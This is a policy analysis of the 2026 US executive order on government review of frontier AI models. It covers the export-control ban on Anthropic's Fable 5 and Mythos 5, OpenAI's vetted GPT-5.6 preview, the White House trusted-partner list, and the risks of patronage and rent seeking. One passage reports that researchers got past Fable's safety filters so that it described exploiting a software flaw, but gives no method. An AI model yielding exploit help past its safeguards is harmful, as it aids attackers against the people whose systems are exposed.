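# Case-by-Case Government Approval of Frontier AI Access and the Risk of Political Patronage

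## How a power to approve can become a reward for loyalty

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Until the summer of 2026, the American companies that built such models chose when to release them and which customers could use them first. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government testing scheme for unreleased models and described it as voluntary. Within a few weeks, as Reddy recounts in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models. It barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in what the Brennan Center (2026) called a chaotic ban, and the public lost access to the model. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted,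 according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials now chose which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official told the network that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. The administration finished the testing scheme's rules in August but had still not published them when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in mid-October.

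Lawyers can argue over whether this amounts to licensing. A licence is a permission that someone must obtain before doing what the law otherwise forbids, and the executive order disclaims any mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. Access approval here means a government decision on whether an AI model may be released, or on who may use it, whether or not the law calls it a licence. In practice it matters more whether a company could ignore the government and go ahead. In June two of the largest companies could not do so, or judged that they could not.

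The trouble with government approval begins with discretion, which is an official's freedom to decide a case without a rule that fixes the answer. Few people object to approval itself, as with drugs and airliners. Officials had a lot of discretion over frontier models in June 2026, when they intervened case by case without clear rules, according to Axios's *AI+ Government* (2026). Discretion over something valuable creates rents, which are profits a firm earns only because the government lets it do what others may not. One example is the extra income of a taxi owner in a city that caps the number of cabs. Economists call firms' efforts to win such profits rent seeking.

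A power to approve can lead to four kinds of abuse. People often confuse them, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who gains from each.

| Term | What happens | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Patronage | Officials give public benefits in return for political loyalty and withhold them from opponents | The officials, in support, and the loyal firm, in business |
| Rent extraction | Officials obtain money, favours or obedience by threatening to withhold an approval | The officials. The firm pays to keep what it would otherwise have had anyway |
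| Regulatory capture | A regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public | The regulated firms, at the expense of customers and would-be competitors |
| Retaliation | Officials use a public power to punish someone for speech or political opposition | Officials, later, if other critics take the warning. The punished firm's rivals may pick up its customers |

One event can fit several rows. If a chief executive gives money to a president's favourite cause and the company's approval arrives the next week, the company may have bought an advantage or bought off a threat, and an observer could not tell which from the payment alone. According to the Virginia Institute's review of *Money for Nothing*, the first would be bribery between private persons and the second would be extortion.

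Capture needs the most care in the AI case because it can look like patronage. Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the unpublished testing rules, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Company size may explain this even if loyalty played no part. Telling capture from patronage requires knowing whether a large company that had criticised the president got the same preview as one that had praised him.

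### From a signature to a favour

Approval can become a reward only if a valuable activity depends on it. A company that has spent heavily on training a model earns nothing from it until release, so whoever controls the release controls the income. A month before the executive order, Turner Loesel (2026) warned in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that an administration can extract concessions from a company when the government alone decides whether its model can earn revenue.

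The criteria also have to be vague or secret. If a published rule allows the sale of any model that scores below 60 on a certain test, a company whose model scores 55 can sell it without owing anyone a favour. Under the executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, uses a classified test to decide which models the scheme covers. Companies then work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that may use a model before its general release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the early access may last. Later in June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

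Vague criteria can also drift. Loesel cites China, where the government required internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to generative AI in 2023. Regulators came to withhold approval until a service satisfied them on "core socialist values". Loesel imagines an American version, in which officials start by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. This is a forecast, and China had no independent courts or opposition party to slow the drift, but no step in the American version would require a new law.

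The person who decides must also gain something from loyalty. A career civil servant gains little from a company chief executive's praise, while an elected politician, or an appointee whom that politician can dismiss, gains more.

When approval criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons. Suppose two companies submit similar models, and one waits a week while the other waits two months. If officials had published their criteria beforehand, a rival, a reporter or a judge could check whether the difference was justified. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the public still could not read the rules, and a month later Conner listed even the range of models they cover as an open question.

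Finally, firms adjust without anyone asking them to. Just Security notes that within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to engage "proactively" with the relevant agencies to be well placed for trusted-partner status. This is standard legal advice and does not show that politics decides approvals. Still, a company that follows it will soon wonder what else might help, and may shelve a critical blog post or send its chief executive to a ceremony. No official has made a threat or an offer at that point, so an investigator would have none to find.

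A hypothetical example shows the size of the incentive. A company has a model that will earn $10 million a day once it goes on sale, so a 30-day delay in approval would cost it $300 million. The company puts the chance of that delay at 50%, which makes its expected loss $150 million. If a friendly gesture toward the government would cut the chance to 40%, the expected loss would fall to $120 million, so the gesture is worth up to $30 million to the company.

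By the same calculation, a critical speech that raises the chance of delay from 50% to 60% costs the company an expected $30 million. Even if the company thinks there is only a one in ten chance that gestures affect the decision, a gesture is still worth $3 million. The example assumes that the delayed sales are lost for good. The loss is smaller if some customers wait a month, though many will not wait when a rival may release a better model in that time. The company has this incentive whenever it believes gestures might matter, whatever the official wants.

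### What economists worked out about permits

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. In his account, established firms more often want the state to control entry than to give them cash, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. His main example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In return for such protection, firms offer the votes and resources that a political party needs. Stigler expected a dominant party to invite these requests and demand more in return for granting them.

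The AI case only partly fits Stigler's theory. The executive order leaves the Treasury and other agencies to design the testing scheme "with AI developers", and Just Security notes that it mentions no other group. But OpenAI said of its own restricted release that such a process should not become "the long-term default", which would be odd if it had secured the process to keep out competitors. Stigler also found that politics helped small firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed daily, and the largest 3.8%. A scheme that favoured three or four giant AI companies would break that pattern.

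Later writers have qualified Stigler's thesis. Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter on his article, note that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although the two are commonly associated. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the thesis's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman makes a milder argument, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that rules that improve safety can still hurt competition because large firms bear the fixed costs more easily. American drug-approval requirements have this effect, as did the bank rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the business. An advantage for big AI companies is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, since any expensive approval process would produce one.

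Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) shifted attention from the winners of licences to what everyone spends trying to win them. India and Turkey capped imports, so a licence to import was "a valuable commodity". Krueger estimated total rents in India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income, mostly from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, Krueger used a sample of goods that cost 547 million lira before duty and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and sold for 3,568 million at wholesale. After allowing wholesalers a 50% markup, Krueger attributed the remaining 1,404 million lira to the licences. Scaled up to all imports, that is about 15% of gross national product. Krueger said both estimates were rough.

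The model behind them is short. People leave farming to chase licences for as long as the chase pays better than the farm. Let *w* be the farm wage, *M* the quantity of imports, *p* the margin that a distributor earns on each unit, *D* the number of workers needed to distribute the imports, and *S* the number of people who seek licences without success. The movement off the farms stops when the average return in the import business, counting losers as well as winners, equals the farm wage:

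*w* = *pM* / (*D* + *S*)

Rearranging gives *pM* − *wD* = *wS*. The left side is the total rent, the income from distribution beyond the wages of the people who do the work. The right side is what the unsuccessful seekers would have earned on the farm. The country therefore loses an amount equal to the total rent, on top of the ordinary cost of the import cap. This result depends on open entry to the contest. Only a handful of companies can build a frontier model, so a contest for approval among them would probably waste a smaller share of the rent and leave more of it to the winner.

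Krueger also described how firms spend money on "influencing the probability" of an award when officials choose the winners. Firms travel to the capital or move there. Some hire officials' relatives, hire officials after they retire, or pay bribes. The $30 million gesture in the invented example is the same kind of spending.

Many firms, however, pay politicians merely to be left alone. McChesney's *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) and *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined* (2002) examine this practice. Suppose Congress considers a tax of $1 on a six-pack of beer. Brewers would lose part of the return on breweries they have already built, and they will pay up to that amount to stop the tax. Their payments go to campaign funds, whereas the tax revenue would have gone to the Treasury. Legislators have names for bills they introduce to attract such payments,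 including "milker bills" and "fetchers". Firms may pay even without an active threat. In 1985, according to a newspaper report that McChesney cites, a brewers' coalition was paying $2,000 appearance fees to members of the tax-writing committees who dropped by its meetings, although nobody was seriously proposing a higher federal beer tax.

Such a threat works only if its target believes it, and McChesney noted that a politician may have to accept short-term losses to be convincing. A threat to withhold access approval is easier to believe than a milker bill, which cannot hurt anyone until it has a majority. An official can hold up an application simply by not answering it, and loses almost nothing by the delay.

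McChesney's account gives two reasons why proof is hard to find. Someone who sees a payment cannot tell whether the payer sought a favour or feared a harm. And a ban on cash would not end the trade, because firms can instead offer endorsements, keep plants open or stay silent about a bill they would normally oppose. McChesney uses both points to argue against limits on campaign donations. Many readers will reject that conclusion, but both points hold without it.

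In *Corruption* (1993), Shleifer and Vishny asked how large a bribe officials will charge for a permit. A single official who controls the permit charges a high bribe, as a monopolist would. Several officials who each control a different necessary permit do more damage, because each raises the bribe without regard for the others, and fewer projects go ahead. If two offices can issue the same permit, applicants go to the cheaper one and the bribe falls towards zero. They judged corruption much more distorting and costly than a tax because it must be kept secret. They wrote about cash, but the same logic applies when officials want praise. An American AI company has no second federal government to apply to. It may face several agencies at once, or a single White House that directs them all. By Shleifer and Vishny's reasoning, the single White House would probably approve more AI models and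 make steadier demands.

### The case for discretion

There is a good case for letting officials use discretion rather than only apply fixed rules, and critics of the 2026 decisions accept a good part of it. The Brennan Center wrote that the government must be involved when AI poses serious risks to national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose model the government had just restricted, argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

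AI risks change faster than agencies can write rules for them. Mythos, an Anthropic model that preceded the order, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. To write a binding rule, an agency ordinarily has to publish a draft, collect and answer comments, and defend the result in court, which commonly takes a year or more. By then companies have released models with abilities that the drafters did not foresee. Careful procedure adds expense even in industries that change slowly. Stigler cites a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of the expense and delay of federal reviews.

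Some of the evidence is rightly kept secret. Publishing a test of a model's hacking skill would reveal which attacks the NSA considers feasible. Officials may also know from intelligence work that a hostile group is trying to obtain a particular model, and be unable to say so.

Fixed rules can be gamed, as Krueger's evidence on import licences shows. When governments allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build capacity they did not need in order to get more licences. When governments allocated them in proportion to applications, too many importers set up, each too small to be efficient. Similarly, an AI developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just under it, a tactic that an official with judgement can recognise but a formula cannot. The largest firms will also have a hand in drafting the rules, if Stigler was even partly right.

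These are good reasons for letting officials act before a rule exists, and for keeping test questions secret. They do less to justify withholding the standard itself, since an examination board can publish its syllabus while keeping the exam paper secret. They also don't explain why officials could not give reasons afterwards, if only to a judge or a committee with security clearance. At present the secrecy extends even to people inside the companies. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* (2026) quotes a critic who pointed out that most laboratory staff hold no clearance. Loesel prefers to rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that has tested models from willing companies since 2024 but has no power to block them. Without that power, officials cannot use approval to reward loyalty, but the government also has nothing to use against a company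 that ignores a bad result.

One argument for case-by-case approval still holds. Officials facing a new kind of danger may honestly not know what they are afraid of until they see it. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that the administration did not know its own requirements, which may be an example of this. But an honest official who cannot state a standard leaves the same record as a partisan one who refuses to state it, so the honest official cannot prove the difference when accused of favoritism.

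### Four questions for any case

Approvals have turned into rewards in some times and places and stayed clean in others. Four questions help to sort the cases.

1. What was the approval worth? Firms have little reason to court an official over a small sum. The best measure is what a refusal or a month's delay would have cost.
2. Who decided, and by what criteria? A career official who applies a published test leaves little room for favours. A president's aide who decides after a private call leaves a lot.
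3. What evidence links outcomes to loyalty? An official's own words or documents are the best kind, followed by a comparison of similar applicants with different politics. Companies filed thousands of requests for exemption from the American tariffs of 2018 to 2020, enough for statistics, whereas frontier models come in handfuls. Timing and motive alone support no more than suspicion. Transformer carries the suspicion that the order against Fable was meant to hurt Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration for almost a year. The feud was real, but OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman had publicly welcomed the executive order, met restrictions in the same month.
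4. What checked the decider? The check may be a legislature, an inspector, a rival agency or judicial review, which is a court's examination of whether an official decision was lawful and reasoned. Speed counts here as much as power. A company that loses $10 million a day will usually settle with the official long before a judge rules.

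## The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defence of government computers, but section 3 covers frontier models. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the classified test of hacking ability and the voluntary scheme. A developer in the scheme would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public would get the model only after those partners, although news reports mostly described the 30 days as a wait before public release. An earlier version of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the change to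 lobbying.

The White House relies on the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, but that disclaimer, in section 3(c), means only that section 3 itself does not authorise a mandatory licence. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws, including export control laws. It also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that thought officials were running a licensing system anyway could not sue them for violating the order.

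In June the scheme did not yet exist. The agencies had until 1 August to finish it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order did not define "covered frontier model". So when the Commerce Department moved against two models ten days after the order was signed, it had no threshold to apply and used a different power.

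### From 9 June to 9 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic meant it for members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by the release. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its filters send requests that touch on hacking or dangerous biology to an older, weaker model.

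Within three days the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Officials first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer, citing Axios. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It explained this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

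The shutdown also affected people who work to make AI and computer networks safer. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days.

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could now supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change that list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which cited the letter. On the same day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners whose participation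 it had "shared with the government". OpenAI did not name these customers, who numbered roughly 20 according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

For the next four days, a few selected users could use the less guarded of Anthropic's two models, while nobody could use the more guarded one. There is a security argument for this seemingly backwards arrangement, since a known engineer at a vetted company poses less risk than an anonymous user restrained only by a filter.

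On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He did not define "alignment". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI the green light, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the company launched the models publicly on 9 July. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted."

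### What an "is informed" letter does

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters usually check published rules to find out whether they need a licence for a given product and customer. BIS can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter stating that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS publishes no draft and collects no comments.

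BIS has fairly often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making machines to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this use as unprecedented. Lutnick's letter covered nearly everyone who was not an American, and it concerned a product that had been under no export control the day before.

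The State, Defense and Energy departments review a company's application for an export licence, but they have no say over the letter that forces the company to apply. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that nobody had run an interagency review before the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing which provisions Lutnick had cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines them. The main one, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to Canadians too, without explaining which military-intelligence use the models served.

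He also cited a provision of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They pointed out that the same part of the act requires an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies a technology for control. They asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it. Kessler's testimony a month later addressed the interagency part of that question.

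### Whether using a model is an export

An export licence is needed only when something is exported, and it is hard to say what is exported, apart from the answer, when a Canadian engineer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on a server. If the same engineer is visiting Seattle, nothing crosses a border, and Commerce has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country.

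So a lot depends on the meaning of "release". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rules for ordinary software support the same reading. Source code can be a deemed export, but the regulations exclude object code, the version a machine runs, even though an engineer can work back from it to something like the source. A Fable user sees less of the technology than someone who has source or object code.

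Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this helps the government: if the possibility of laborious reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a model one. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because distillation is a real danger for frontier models. Anthropic has repeatedly complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way.

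Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible on its face and distinguished three things Commerce might be controlling. The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would reach only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Export law might also cover dangerous answers, since the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a working hacking tool could be such an item. That theory supports a ban on certain answers, but to ban the whole model on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

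The legal case is weakest for controlling use of the running model alone. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House probably would not have passed it if everyone agreed that existing law already did this. The administration had also given up a stronger legal basis in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that put the weights of advanced models on the control list.

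Sanctions law is not an easy substitute. The Treasury has used its emergency powers to stop some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred it from using those powers against "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers.

### What a judge could have reviewed

People harmed by an unreasonable federal decision normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A judge can then ask for the agency's reasons and strike down a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Treating two similar applicants differently without explanation is a standard example of arbitrariness.

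The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts the government's export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution, for instance by punishing it for speech, or that they acted wholly outside the power Congress gave them, which lawyers call acting *ultra vires*. The second claim is hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that argued the act did not allow Commerce to put it on its export blacklist. The court held that the company had to show a breach of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and that it had not done so.

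For Fable 5, this means a judge could consider whether Commerce had any power over remote use. The judge could not ask whether the evidence of danger was good enough or why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, the questions that would expose favouritism.

The only known suit against the order came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, as *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, and described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond both the export act and the emergency-powers act that sanctions rest on, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion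 LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was no ban left for a judge to suspend. The suit appears to have produced no ruling on whether using a model is an export. Federal courts generally decline to judge an order that the government has withdrawn, unless there is a real prospect that the government will reimpose it. The letter had its effect within 18 days, less time than almost any court would have needed to reach a final decision on its merits.

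Anthropic was not a party to the case. When asked about it, the company pointed to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". Eleven days earlier it had written that the order was neither transparent nor fair. Anthropic had been willing to go to court in March, when it sued the Pentagon over another matter. But it had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks before the ban, at a valuation above $900 billion, and its newest product was off the market. Wingrove and Metz report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a frequent target of the administration's anger, took a hands-off role in the talks, which helped to reduce friction. One would expect this behavior from a company whose product an official can restore with a signature, but also from a sensible company dealing with a regulator that has a fair complaint.

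### The evidence for a security motive

Officials had reason to worry about these models before anyone reported a weakness, because Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to release widely. Fable 5 gave the public a model of the same class with filters added, so a gap in those filters was more serious than it would have been in a weaker model.

The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. Amazon stood to lose money from a ban, so its report is harder to dismiss as a rival's attempt to hurt Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the weakness gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon". He added that officials sent the letter only after they had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and the company had refused.

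The events that followed also fit a security motive. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Commerce then lifted the controls. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for official testing, and early access to its reports on hostile users. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the conditions included a commitment to look for security risks proactively. Officials can legitimately demand such things from a company with a dangerous product. Nobody has reported a demand for money, praise or silence, though Lutnick's June letter also mentions unspecified commitments on "protocols and standards and releases".

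The technical case for the ban is much weaker. Anthropic tested older, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, on the examples in Amazon's report. All the models it named found the same software flaws. Amazon had got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the ban denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese model.

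Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action. The government could have responded by publishing its own tests. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the Commerce Department body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says, however, that researchers at the centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public does not know when the researchers tested the old safeguards, or what they told Lutnick before 12 June.

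The government's account has another weakness. An unnamed official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. That reason is unrelated to the gap in the filters and would apply to any model with similar abilities, whoever made it.

### The evidence for hostility

By June the administration and Anthropic had been in open conflict for months. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use of its models. A week before the letter, a presidential directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that impose such limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated Commerce's action, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar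 controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout.

Later rulings in the Pentagon dispute were mixed. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon in a separate case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Even the August ruling concerns officials other than Lutnick, who signed the letter. Hegseth's pleasure shows how he felt about Anthropic, but no public document or remark ties Lutnick's decision to anything the company had said.

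The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. Contacting a decision-maker about a pending case, outside the record and without the other parties, is known in law as an ex parte contact. Jassy may simply have been reporting a danger. Without a record of who called whom, and of what Lutnick had read when he signed, outsiders can't tell whether the White House was acting on a security report or using it as a pretext.

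The ban ended quickly, which is some evidence that officials were not pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. If they had wanted to cripple the company just before its listing, they could have kept the licence requirement in place for months, and a court would have struggled to stop them.

### How the two companies fared

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A binding letter that threatened criminal charges | A request |
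| When it stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody for 14 days, then listed organisations, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 customers |
| Delay for the general public | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |
| Relations with the Pentagon | In court | Under contract |

The last row of the table suggests political favoritism. OpenAI had struck a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic in February, and four months later it was treated more leniently. But the companies also responded differently. Anthropic, by the government's account, refused a request to hold its model back. OpenAI agreed to such a request, though it publicly objected to the process. The government may have been punishing Anthropic for refusing, and might have done the same to a company it favored.

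OpenAI also made its choice two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In July, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward if the scheme was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that agrees to any request made since the 12 June letter may therefore be doing so willingly or out of fear.

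The events of June 2026 don't separate obedience from loyalty, because no company friendly to the administration refused a request and no hostile one agreed straight away. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who gets access to the newest models, and her objection holds even if every official involved acted from honest fear. The four House members had asked Lutnick for the missing evidence in their fifth question, which asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard and, if so, what the results were.

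## The White House list of trusted partners

AI companies were choosing their own early users years before the government took an interest. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages because it worried about propaganda, and it shared the model with selected partners along the way. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces today's tiers of access back to that release. By spring 2026, Anthropic had a consortium called Project Glasswing and OpenAI had a similar one called Daybreak, and both companies often gave their big corporate customers access first.

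A company can also favour some customers over others, and nobody could appeal against Anthropic's decisions about who got access. But a bank that Anthropic turned away could still ask OpenAI. A single government list covering both companies would remove that option.

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that officials had taken over choosing the partners, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners, which left Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. A White House official told CNBC in response that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

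Evidence from October favours CNBC's sources. In a lawsuit, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had to describe the documents it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of the 30 are messages to AI laboratories (27 emails and one Commerce Department letter) that name the partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The office says it is withholding the messages because the names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes.

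The procedure seems to start with a laboratory sending the office a list of customers. Officials review the list and send back the names that may use the model. This makes it easier for an official to keep out a critic, by striking a name, than to let in a friend, whom the laboratory must first list. However, a phone call to the laboratory might be enough to get the friend listed.

The earliest message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, and the latest from 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before they finished a written framework for it, and they continued long after lifting the June restrictions. The Commerce letter is probably the one in which Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex. The White House's denial may still be true in a narrow sense, since no known law requires a laboratory to hand over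 its customer list. After the Fable ban, though, a laboratory would have had reason to fear refusing.

### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

The June executive order also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. It collects reports of flaws from different industries and decides which are most urgent. This is useful when AI models can find flaws faster than engineers can fix them.

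Only one of CNBC's sources, who was anonymous, said that GOLD EAGLE would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The White House's press release covers only the work on flaws. The emails naming partners began almost three weeks before GOLD EAGLE launched, so the cyber director's office was clearing partners without it.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's suit over the framework, points out that the White House has not identified GOLD EAGLE's participants, their terms or its legal basis. The clearinghouse depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share information about threats but does not create a clearinghouse or authorize anyone to run one. The law's protections were due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended them, and a senior official admitted at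 the launch that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

Membership may be valuable in itself. The law firm Paul Hastings, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, advised clients to confirm their contacts at the federal cybersecurity agency so that they could receive alerts "if and when" GOLD EAGLE distributes them more widely. Until then, non-members may hear about dangerous flaws later than members.

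### What early access is worth

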